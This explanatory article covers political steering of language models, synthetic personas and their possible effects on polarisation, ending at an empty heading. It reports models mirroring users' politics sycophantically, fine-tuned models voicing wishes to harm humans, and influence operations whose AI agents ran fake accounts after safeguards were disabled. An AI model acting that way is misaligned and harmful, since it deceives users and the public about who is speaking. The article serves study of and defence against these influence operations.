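# Political steering of language models and the effect of synthetic personas on public debate

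## What political steering and synthetic personas are

Political steering of a language model means changing the political views its answers express. A language model generates text by predicting it, and the same model can argue for a carbon tax in one conversation and against it in the next. A persona is a described identity (age, job, beliefs, party, way of talking) that someone tells a model to speak as. It becomes a synthetic persona when the model's text appears under that identity and readers take it, or could easily take it, for a person expressing their own opinions. One operator can run many synthetic personas at once, and researchers disagree about how much this matters for public debate.

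### How a model comes to speak as someone

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers adjust the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, until it predicts books, news articles and forum threads well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that predicting a forum discussion well requires some grasp of the people in it, including their goals and writing style, and that a model therefore learns to simulate a large cast of characters. Developers then train the model further on dialogues, which makes one character, the helpful assistant, answer by default. The researchers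 are unsure how complete this account is, but it helps explain why a sentence or two of instruction can change who seems to be speaking.

Such instructions usually go into the system prompt, standing text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, calls the deploying party the operator and allows operators to assign a persona within limits that Anthropic sets.

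Suppose an operator asks the same model "Should the government tax carbon emissions?" three times, with a different persona in the system prompt each time. The answers in this example are invented.

| Persona | Answer |
|---|---|
| Retired oil-field mechanic, 67, west Texas, Republican | "No. It makes my drive to the doctor dearer and the weather won't notice." |
| Nurse, 31, Seattle, Democrat | "Yes, and years ago. I see what smoke season does to people's lungs." |
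| Bakery owner, 45, Ohio, no party | "Maybe, if the money comes back to us. My ovens run on gas." |

The model's parameters were the same all three times, and only the text before the question changed. The mechanic's answer also fits a stereotype. Many real retired oil workers would answer differently, so a fluent answer in character doesn't show that the persona matches the people it describes.

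### Four routes of steering

The example uses a persona instruction, which is the easiest method. The instruction can be a label ("you are a socialist") or a page of biography. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that richer descriptions moved larger models further towards the extremes of the economic left–right axis but made no difference in models with fewer than eight billion parameters.

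Cues about the user can also shift a model's answers, often unintentionally. Such a cue might be "I am a conservative", whereas a persona instruction would be "you are a conservative". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift towards the views its user appears to hold. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated two kinds of cue. They gave thirteen models short accounts of political events with evidence for both sides, and added a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion with no identity attached, or both. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the thirteen tested, scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Models that shifted easily in response to stated opinions did not necessarily shift in response to identity labels, or vice versa. In five of the models, the researchers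 also assigned a persona through the system prompt. This moved the model's starting position but did little to change the effect of the user's cues, so a model with a fixed persona can still answer different users differently.

The cue can be as slight as a choice of words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions using opposing political terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Some adaptation to a user is normal and helpful, so *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reserves the term "perspective sycophancy" for excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint. Applying the term therefore requires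 a judgment about how much mirroring is excessive.

A developer, or anyone who has downloaded a model, can also alter its parameters by continuing its training on chosen political text. The new slant then persists without any instruction in the prompt and becomes part of the model's default leaning, the position its answers show when nobody has assigned a persona. The side effects can be hard to foresee. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training on insecure computer code, a narrow and apolitical task, produced models that expressed a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations.

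The remaining method, activation steering, changes neither the prompt nor the parameters. While a model generates text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in those numbers associated with a trait, then strengthen or weaken the pattern as the model writes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns that control character traits, and *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) applies the idea to partisanship.

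Anyone can steer a language model by writing a prompt. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, note that training and activation steering are generally more effective, but that most users lack the computing power or the access to a model's internals that these methods require.

### Measuring steerability

Political steerability is how far, in which directions and how reliably someone can move a model's expressed political views. Distance and direction are easy to confuse, because models do not all start from the same place. Miehling and colleagues handle this with an index. They put a number of statements into the system prompt as principles to abide by, ask the model whether it would say various other statements of the same kind, and estimate from its yes and no answers how strongly it shows the trait. They do the same without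 the principles to get a baseline. The index for one direction is then:

(distance from the baseline to the extreme − distance from the steered answers to the extreme) ÷ distance between the two extremes

Each distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one probability distribution into another. In a simplified example using single numbers, a model gives the liberal answer 70% of the time. Liberal principles raise this to 90%, for an index of 0.2, and conservative principles lower it to 40%, for an index of 0.3. The index is larger for the move to the right, but the model used two thirds of the 30 points available on the liberal side and fewer than half of the 70 available on the conservative side. Whether the model is "easier to steer right" depends on whether one compares the size of each shift or the share of the available room it used, and studies of steering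 do not all make the same comparison.

The index does not measure reliability. A persona that opposes the carbon tax when the question is worded one way and supports it when the wording changes has a large range but is a poor impersonator.

### Uses that deceive nobody

Miehling and colleagues want more steerable models for the sake of pluralism. They think a model that can represent many value systems is better than one that gives everybody the average view. An assistant that helps a religious conservative think through a school-board question in terms that person accepts is steerable in this sense. Debate practice needs the same ability. Askell and colleagues list balanced treatment of controversial topics as a default that operators may switch off when they openly provide one-sided material for debaters. Survey researchers can also test a draft questionnaire on personas to find confusing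 items before they pay for human respondents, which doesn't require the personas to represent the public accurately.

In each of these cases, everyone involved knows that a model is speaking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for the models behind ChatGPT, restricts how the models are used rather than what they are able to do. It rules out "targeted or scaled" manipulation and the erosion of participation in civic processes. Some cases fall in between and are harder to judge. Someone who lacks the time or language skills to write to a legislator might have a model draft the letter. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) think such tools could widen civic participation if users disclose them and impersonate nobody.

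### From hired staff to model-run accounts

Political impersonation online is older than language models. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran an influence operation, which is an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion or behaviour. Its paid staff posed as Americans on social media. Schroeder and colleagues treat the operation as the human-run baseline. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The operation also aimed to spread distrust, and these findings do not rule out that it did. Because people had to write the posts, there was a limit to how many they could produce and how quickly they could adapt them.

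Language models loosen that limit. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations that used its models. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian case. The Iranian operation involved seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian one ran a fake Latin American think tank through people who did not know whom they were working for, and humans still did much of the work.

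In other recent campaigns they did much less. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that groups in Iran, China and Israel had released hundreds of AI agents, programs in which a model operates software and completes tasks by itself. The agents opened fake accounts on the large platforms, wrote the posts and coordinated them. Most of the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. The campaigns were crude and much less advanced than the adaptive "AI swarms" that Schroeder and colleagues warn of.

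### Three things called polarisation

The usual fear is that such campaigns will polarise debate, but polarisation has at least three meanings. Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, separates them using decades of American survey data. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on issues, or the clustering of opinion at the extremes. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the groups are, whether or not they are right. Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other, which surveys commonly measure with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

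In a hypothetical town, supporters of two parties spend a summer reading furious posts about the carbon tax that all appear to come from the other party. The numbers in this example are also invented.

| Measure | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties' average positions (seven-point scale) | 2 | 2 |
| Gap that voters believe exists | 2 | 4 |
| Warmth towards own party minus warmth towards the other | 25 | 45 |

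Nobody in the town has changed their mind about the tax, so a survey of only policy views would show no polarisation, while a feeling thermometer would show a lot. The opposite can also happen, if the parties move apart on policy but neighbours still like each other.

In the United States, ideological division and dislike of the other party have in fact followed different trends. Using data that end in 2012, Lelkes found that the American public as a whole had not split into two ideological camps, although people who identified with a party had grown more consistent in their views. Over the same decades, partisans' ratings of the other party fell sharply while their ratings of their own held steady. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, quotes the political scientist Shanto Iyengar and coauthors making a similar point, that people can dislike the other side without holding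 extreme opinions on issues.

The ideological part of that picture needs updating. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) group survey respondents by the similarity of their answers and track the distance between the groups up to 2024. According to the University of Cambridge, where the work was done, division has increased by 64% since 1988, with nearly all of the increase after 2008. Most of the years from 2008 to 2024 came before language models could write a convincing post, which matters for any claim about AI's role in the increase.

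Synthetic personas may have the most influence on how voters perceive each other. Kleinfeld (2023), in *Polarization, Democracy, and Political Violence in the United States*, reviews a decade of research and concludes that American voters are less ideologically polarised than they think, with the largest errors among the most politically engaged. Mistaken beliefs about the other party's views appear to drive much of the dislike between the parties, and correcting them can reduce it. Invented extremists in a comment thread could plausibly increase that dislike, though this is an inference from studies of corrections, whose effects can fade within a week. More dislike does not necessarily mean more danger, since experiments that reduced it did not change people's attitudes to political violence and antidemocratic tactics.

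### The chain of claims

To get from "models can play partisans" to "models are polarising debate", four claims have to hold:

1. Someone can steer a model into a chosen political position and keep it there.
2. Readers take the resulting personas for people.
3. People notice these personas and update their own views, or their picture of what others think.
4. Those updates leave debate more polarised, in a sense that the claimant can name.

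Most research on steering addresses only the claim about models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues state that they did not test effects on users. In the 2016 operation, people wrote the posts, so impersonation was not a problem, but few users saw many of them and no one could detect a change in opinion. A decade later, DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

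An assistant that is open about being an AI, and so impersonates no one, could move the political views of a conservative and a progressive further apart by giving them different accounts of the same issue. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues worry about this possibility, which still depends on users believing what they read.

Successful persuasion might also reduce polarisation. Schroeder and colleagues, who present the harms as conditional, describe operators who plant the same opinion in communities on both sides to create a "synthetic consensus" that looks like common ground. If that worked, the two sides would move closer together, towards a position the operator chose.

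## Why many apparently independent voices can change a debate

A synthetic consensus can work only because people treat other people's opinions as evidence, which is usually reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether a carbon tax is popular in their town can't poll everyone, but can read what the neighbours write. Ten neighbours who each came to support the tax separately are better evidence than one neighbour who posted ten times.

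### What ten comments are worth

Suppose a comment on the town's news site supports the tax with probability 0.6 if most residents favour it and 0.4 if most oppose it. Each supporting comment is then 1.5 times as likely if most residents favour the tax. A reader starts with even odds and sees ten supporting comments. If the commenters wrote independently, the reader can multiply the ten ratios, which gives odds of about 58 to 1, or a 98% chance that most residents favour the tax.

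Now let the reader allow a 1% chance that one operator wrote all ten comments, and assume that such an operator would have backed either side with equal chance. The probability of seeing ten supporting comments becomes:

- if the majority favours the tax, 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0110
- if the majority opposes it, 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051

The chance that the majority favours the tax is then 0.0110 ÷ (0.0110 + 0.0051), or about 68%. Such a small suspicion weakens the evidence so much because ten independent commenters would hardly ever all agree. Even in a town that likes the tax, it would happen only about 0.6% of the time. After reading all ten comments, the reader should think there is about a 62% chance that an operator wrote them.

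Adding more comments on the same side makes things worse for the operator. Twenty unanimous comments would leave this reader at almost exactly 50%. Seven supporting comments and three opposing ones would leave the reader at 84%, if the reader suspects only operators who write for one side. A competent operator would therefore plant some opposing comments.

The example shows two harms. A credulous reader ends up 98% sure of something because of one operator's work. A suspicious reader stays at 68% even when ten real neighbours wrote the comments, and so discards most of what they said. The second harm can occur without any fake comments, as long as readers believe there might be some. Schroeder and colleagues worry about both. They point out that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of averaged guesses to beat expert ones, depends on people judging independently, because errors from a single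 source don't cancel out. They also expect some operators to welcome exposure, since it spreads doubt about everyone else, and expect people to accuse genuine users of being bots to discredit them.

### Norms and silence

The reader in the example only wants to know what the majority thinks, but most people also care what the majority thinks of them. A social norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group do or approve of, and conformity means adjusting one's opinions or behaviour to fit it. People sometimes conform because they infer that the others know something. They also conform to avoid ridicule or losing friends, and may then agree in public without having changed their minds.

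The spiral of silence is a theory about this second kind of conformity. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German survey researcher, proposed it in the 1970s. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinion seems to be winning and speak up less when they feel outnumbered. Their silence makes their side look smaller still, which discourages others who agree with them. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the theory predicts changes in what people express, not in what they privately believe. The opinion that comes to dominate may be that of a more confident minority.

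Björn Ross and colleagues built a computer model of this process in 2019, and Cabrera and colleagues reused its rules. It is an agent-based model, meaning a population of simulated individuals who each follow a few simple instructions. Every agent has an opinion for or against something, which never changes, and a fixed willingness to self-censor. Every agent also has a level of confidence, which does change. At each step the agent looks at the neighbours in its network who are currently speaking and works out

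(neighbours who agree − neighbours who disagree) ÷ all neighbours who are speaking

The result raises or lowers the agent's confidence. The agent speaks as long as its confidence exceeds its willingness to self-censor and otherwise stays silent. When an agent is silent, the others leave it out of their sums.

An agent with three speaking neighbours who agree with it and two who disagree has a score of (3 − 2) ÷ 5, or 0.2, so its confidence grows. Adding four neighbouring bots that always disagree changes the score to (3 − 6) ÷ 9, or −0.33, and the agent's confidence falls at every step. If the agent goes quiet, the neighbours who agree with it have one fewer supporter counted in their own scores. Some of them may then go quiet too, although nobody has changed their mind.

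In the 2019 simulations, bots making up 2–4% of a highly polarised network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two cases out of three, depending on where the bots sat and how dense the network was. The simulated population starts out about evenly divided, so the bots only have to break a tie, not overturn a majority. By symmetry, each side should win about half the time without bots. If "tipping" means that the bots' side wins, the bots raised its chances from about one half to two thirds. The agents also cannot recognise a bot or leave the conversation.

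Who people listen to matters a good deal in these models. Cabrera and colleagues divided 1,000 agents into communities and found that a silenced opinion survived more easily when the communities were small, numerous and loosely connected. This held only when the minority made up at least about 30% of the population; below that, hardly anyone in the minority kept speaking. *Bringing Reference Groups Back* (Wang, 2014) gave agents both the mass media and a reference group, the circle of people whose opinion they care about. A spiral of silence was no longer guaranteed, and whether it lasted depended on how strong the media were relative to the group. Private and public opinion can also differ without anyone being outnumbered. In one version of the model in *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024), agents come to agree privately but keep taking different positions in public.

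### Minorities that do not budge

Another family of models lets opinions change and is used to study how many stubborn individuals it takes to convert everyone else. These models usually start from the naming game. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) describes its rules. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker shares one opinion from their list with a randomly chosen listener. If the listener's list already includes that opinion, both drop all their other opinions. If not, the listener adds it. In the paper, everyone starts with opinion B except a committed minority, which holds A and never changes its opinion.

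*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011) puts the threshold for this game at about 10%. Below it, the time needed to convert the population grows exponentially with the population's size, so a large society never converts. Above it, the time grows only logarithmically, so the change is fast. The threshold depends on details that nobody would know how to measure in a real debate. It falls to about 7% if only the listener updates. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), it lies between 10% and 40% if some people are more committed than others. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5% to 40% across observational and model-based studies.

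*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and placed in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the other participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

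This is good evidence that tipping points exist among real people, but weak evidence about where they lie in politics. Participants had no stake in what to call a photograph, and they lost money by holding out. Someone who opposes a carbon tax has reasons for it and loses little by continuing to disagree with strangers. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure and that emotional attachment to the status quo would add resistance, although their model predicted only a slightly higher threshold for people biased towards the existing convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) varied the network and the agents' movement and found that the way agents meet also matters.

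If any such threshold applies to political talk, it applies to the people someone actually hears from. A thousand synthetic personas would be a tiny share of the users on a platform with hundreds of millions, but they would make up a quarter of a forum that has 3,000 real members. Small communities would therefore be the natural target. The theory doesn't yet support much more than this. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes the effort to connect these models more closely to data as still under way.

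### How badly people judge climate opinion

All of these mechanisms affect what people believe about others' opinions. On climate policy, those beliefs are very inaccurate. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what share of the country held various views. They compared the answers with national polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

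| View | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax, returned through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Supports renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Supporters of the carbon tax outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but the average American believed roughly the reverse. People in every state underestimated support, and Republicans guessed only 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats. Even an estimate based only on Republicans' views should have been higher for the carbon tax. Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. Sparkman and colleagues found tentative signs of three causes: people assume that others think as they do, they generalise from where they live, and some follow conservative news.

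The pattern extends beyond the United States. Andre and colleagues surveyed people in 125 countries in a study published in 2024. Our World in Data reports that 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but the average guess was that 43% of their compatriots would, and people guessed too low in every country. A general willingness to give does not guarantee support for a particular law. Interviewed for Eco-Business' *Why the global backing for climate action is ‘underestimated’*, the researchers warned that support for a policy such as a carbon tax would depend on its details, its perceived fairness and who spoke up for it.

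Part of the error may have little to do with climate or politics. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five experiments in Germany and the United States by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, who argue that people are bad at estimating proportions and pull extreme values towards the middle. In the first survey, 37% of participants said they were willing to donate 1% of their household income to an environmental charity, and 4% did so when offered the chance. Participants guessed 34% and 23%. They slightly underestimated willingness and guessed almost six times the true figure for action, so a general tendency to underestimate other people can't explain both errors. But a pull towards 50% would turn the American figure of 67% into perhaps 55%, not 37%, unless people start from a guess well below half. The American underestimate therefore probably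 has some further cause.

Synthetic personas are unlikely to have caused this misperception, since Sparkman and colleagues published before ChatGPT existed. The surveys show that people across a whole country can be wrong about what the majority thinks, and stay wrong, without anyone orchestrating it. They also complicate the ethics of manipulation slightly. Inventing many opponents of the carbon tax would reinforce an existing mistake, while inventing many supporters might make people's estimates more accurate by deceiving them about who was speaking.

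Researchers have tested whether changing those estimates changes anything else by telling people the real figures, and the effects were modest. When Tiede and colleagues told participants that 68% of people were willing to donate, more of them said they would donate too, but there was no clear effect on actual donations. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in 11 countries, where people underestimated the prevalence of pro-climate views by between 7.5 and 20.8 points. Correcting them had almost no effect. Their willingness to voice a pro-climate opinion, the outcome the spiral of silence most directly predicts, rose slightly, but the margin of error included zero.

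These results should lower estimates of how much damage a fake majority can do, but they don't settle the matter, because a single statistic from a researcher is a weak stimulus. A Stanford psychologist who was not involved in the experiments told Milligan that people may need repeated messages, or may need to experience a norm directly rather than read about it. A crowd of personas that appeared in someone's feed every day for a year would provide that kind of experience.

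### What a swarm adds

Schroeder and colleagues have this sort of persistent crowd in mind when they write about AI swarms. Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the face-naming experiment, is one of them. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories,
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to engagement, to the platform and to how people respond,
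- need very little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

Older botnets repeated the same message on a schedule to push it up the rankings. Careful readers could spot the repetition and suspect a single author, and platforms' software could detect accounts that behaved too similarly to be a coincidence. A swarm removes these clues because its personas can disagree about details, use local slang, post at irregular hours and remember past arguments. Schroeder and colleagues also expect operators to run very large numbers of small experiments on wording and keep whatever works.

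Their explanation of synthetic consensus is roughly that the swarm plants the same story, adapted to each audience, in communities that have little contact with each other. Its accounts then like and share the posts. Members of each community see what looks like broad agreement among people similar to themselves. This sways them more than the evidence does, and some of these real people then spread the story themselves. Because the agreement seems to cross party lines, it looks more trustworthy than a partisan campaign would.

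Each step in this sequence is plausible, and research on norms and independence supports several of them separately, but nobody has observed the full sequence. Schroeder and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on whether platforms reward coordinated posting. They mention developments that could weaken the effect, such as growing scepticism about unverified content and people moving to smaller groups. Moving to private groups, however, exposes people to fewer opposing views. If users respond to a flood of fake accounts by trusting only famous or verified ones, and ranking systems mostly show those accounts, ordinary people also lose their audience.

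### Fake majorities and fake extremists

An operator who wants a carbon tax to look popular will run personas that all support it. Readers who oppose the tax may stop saying so, and undecided readers may gradually come to support it. Public debate then looks more united, so "polarisation" is the wrong word for the harm.

An operator who wants the town to quarrel will instead run furious personas on both sides. These change what each side thinks the other is like, though readers learn little from them about which side is bigger. If real supporters of the tax average 5 on a seven-point scale and real opponents average 3, the true gap is 2. Suppose the operator then adds posts until one in five on each side comes from a persona at the end of the scale, at 7 for supporters and 1 for opponents. The averages that a reader sees are now 5.4 and 2.6, so the apparent gap is 2.8. Perceived polarisation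 has risen by 40%, although no resident has changed their view. This assumes that readers weigh all posts equally, but most people probably remember the worst posts best. If moderates also find the thread unpleasant and leave, the planted posts become a larger share of what remains.

The standard models fit the first operator better than the second. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2012) puts two opposed committed groups into the naming game. A conference abstract on the same model, *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Sreenivasan, Xie and colleagues), gives the critical point as about 16% of the population on each side. Below that size, one opinion dominates for a very long time before the other can displace it. Above it, neither can win, so the committed groups block a consensus. But the model doesn't capture perceived or affective polarisation,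 because its agents have no beliefs about what the other camp is like and no feelings towards it. Schroeder and colleagues describe the two-sided case in words, as "segmented realities" that an operator tailors to each community to keep the communities apart.

### Scarce attention

Perhaps the most serious objection is that most people will never notice the personas, and those who do won't care. Few users saw much of the Russian operation of 2016. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, review studies that found bots were well connected to one another but to very few humans. Strangers also influence people less than friends do. Cabrera and colleagues cite research on customer reviews that found experienced users relied more on their friends' opinions than on the crowd's, and other work that found what people saw on social media shifted their sense of public opinion only slightly.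 On this view, making text cheaper to produce changes little, because a lack of text never held propagandists back.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI can help overcome the limits of that operation's human staff. An account that has spent a year in a gardening group, answering questions and remembering people's names, is no longer a stranger to its members. This answers the objection about strangers better than the one about attention, since thousands of such accounts would still compete for the same few hours that people spend reading.

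Two simulations address the attention problem. In *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), agents can attend to only a limited number of posts. Bots did more damage by getting into enough of the network than by writing eye-catching content, and more by targeting users at random than by targeting the best-connected ones. In Keijzer and Mäs's model, an agent is more likely to adopt a neighbour's belief the more beliefs the two already share. A very active bot changed its contacts' beliefs so much that they no longer had enough in common with their friends to pass anything on. A less active bot's beliefs spread further because its contacts stayed similar enough to their friends to influence them.

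A small direct audience doesn't prove that a campaign had no influence. Keijzer and Mäs add that one study which found no effect from the Russian accounts included only twelve users connected to them and took place a year after the election. But their result also undercuts the usual fear of AI personas, which is mostly about volume. If quiet bots spread beliefs further than busy ones, how many accounts and posts an operator can produce may matter less than whether a few of those accounts connect with users. Experiments on whether people conform to AI agents can test part of this, although laboratory participants, unlike platform users, have to pay attention to the agents.

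## How far a prompt moves a model's political answers

A synthetic persona might post in a gardening group for a year before it mentions the carbon tax, but it is useful to its operator only if it then takes the side the operator chose, however the subject comes up. Researchers have mostly tested whether a prompt can ensure this by giving models political questionnaires written for people.

### How a questionnaire audit works

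Researchers usually measure a model's political leaning with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and one for libertarian to authoritarian. An auditor puts each proposition into a prompt, tells the model to choose one of the four answers and scores the results. The coordinates without a persona in the prompt estimate the model's default leaning, and their distance from the coordinates with a persona estimates how far the persona moved the model.

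The quiz's makers don't publish the scoring formula. *Navigating the digital spectrum* inferred the weights from the coordinates the website returned for 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social score. The remaining proposition, on restraining monopolies, counts towards neither. With these weights, a model that always picks the first answer, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis, so it looks authoritarian without responding to the content. A model that answers at random ends up near the centre and looks moderate.

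The researchers cancelled out such habits by reversing the order of the answers and their labels in a balanced way. The smallest of their eight models, Gemma 3 1B, then stayed near the centre under every persona. Its individual answers matched the persona's direction about half the time, as expected by chance. A central score can therefore mean that a model isn't responding to the questions at all.

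### Default leanings

Most audits find that most models lean left of centre. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on a Pew Research Center typology quiz, 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys, and the Political Compass. All six leaned left on all three. On the survey questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time, and 75% to 82% of the time on the 293 questions that most divide the parties.

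The researchers then added one sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican who wanted the model's view. On a set of 500 partisan questions, the share of answers closer to the Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. These sentences describe the user, so the shift is sycophancy rather than the adoption of a persona, but it complicates the idea that a model has default political answers. Perhaps the plain prompt also implies a particular kind of user. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably asking these questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time.

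On this reading, part of the left lean comes from models tailoring their answers to a researcher presumed to be left-leaning. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour may not match the computation behind it. When they added a sentence identifying the user as a university researcher, the answers were almost unchanged. This would happen either if the models had already assumed the user was a researcher or if that information had no effect on their answers.

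The measured lean also depends on whether a model answers a questionnaire or votes on policy. According to Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Sakhawat and colleagues placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass. Timoneda also reports that Barmettler had models vote in 48 past Swiss referendums and found that most of them leaned left on questionnaires but voted as moderates would. Evidence on xAI's Grok conflicts. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that puts it with the left-leaning majority and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight.

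### Twelve personas and seven models

For an operator who writes the system prompt, a model's default political position matters less than how far a prompt can move it. The broadest test of this on recent commercial models is *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, addressed to the model in the second person ("You believe..."). The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian), each in three strengths from moderate to radical. Seven models answered a 70-item questionnaire under each persona and once without one, and the researchers repeated everything ten times, which gave 63,700 responses. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview.

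The persona accounted for 88% of the variance, or total spread, in scores on the economic axis and 93% on an axis running from progress to tradition. The choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively. Differences in how particular models responded to particular personas accounted for a further 8% and 5%.

The personas' share of the variance is large partly because Bućan and colleagues wrote them to span the ideological space, as they acknowledge. Suppose two models always score 10 points apart, whatever the persona. If three personas move the models' average score to 10, 50 and 90 on a 100-point scale, the persona accounts for 98% of the variance and the model for 2%. If milder personas move the average only to 45, 50 and 55, the persona accounts for 40% and the model for 60%, even though the models still score 10 points apart. For the same reason, Sakhawat and colleagues got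 the reverse of the 2026 result when they held the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. They found that model identity explained more than 90% of the variance.

Bućan and colleagues fairly argue that the models' small share was not guaranteed, since a model whose answers stayed the same across prompts would have raised it. Without a persona, though, Qwen chose the neutral answer 82% of the time and Gemini 6%, so the small share doesn't mean that the models answer alike by default.

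The distances are more informative than the shares because they don't depend on how the other personas performed. The average shift from a model's starting position across all 12 personas ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2, measured across two 100-point axes. On a separate axis from authority (0) to liberty (100), the most extreme authoritarian persona lowered the models' average score from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models crossed the midpoint.

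The models rarely refused to answer. In the main data, ten answers were still missing after one retry, and six of those were refusals. Because the required single-label format may discourage refusals, the researchers also ran a small check with a prompt that explicitly allowed them. They tested only DeepSeek, which refused 5 of 420 items (1.2%). Neutral answers were also less common under the radical left persona, at 2% compared with 38% when no persona was present.

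Stronger language did not always produce a stronger effect. On the economic axis, five of the seven models ended up less far left under the radical version of the left persona than under the middle version. Bućan and colleagues call this saturation. It could reflect safety training against extreme answers, a limit to what the model learned, or a radical persona that disagrees with some of the questionnaire's milder left-wing items. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Miehling and colleagues similarly found that adding more principles to older models' system prompts usually increased the steering but sometimes reduced it.

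Personas also shifted the models' answers in similar ways. The researchers compared which items shifted most in each model. Under the strongest personas, the average rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.66 for the libertarian to 0.81 for the economic right, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Under moderate personas, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. The more extreme the persona, the more similar the shifts were across the seven companies' models. The models may have learned these personas from similar text, or some may have learned from others' output. Either way, an operator who spreads personas over several companies' models would gain less variety than expected.

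### Combinations that models resist

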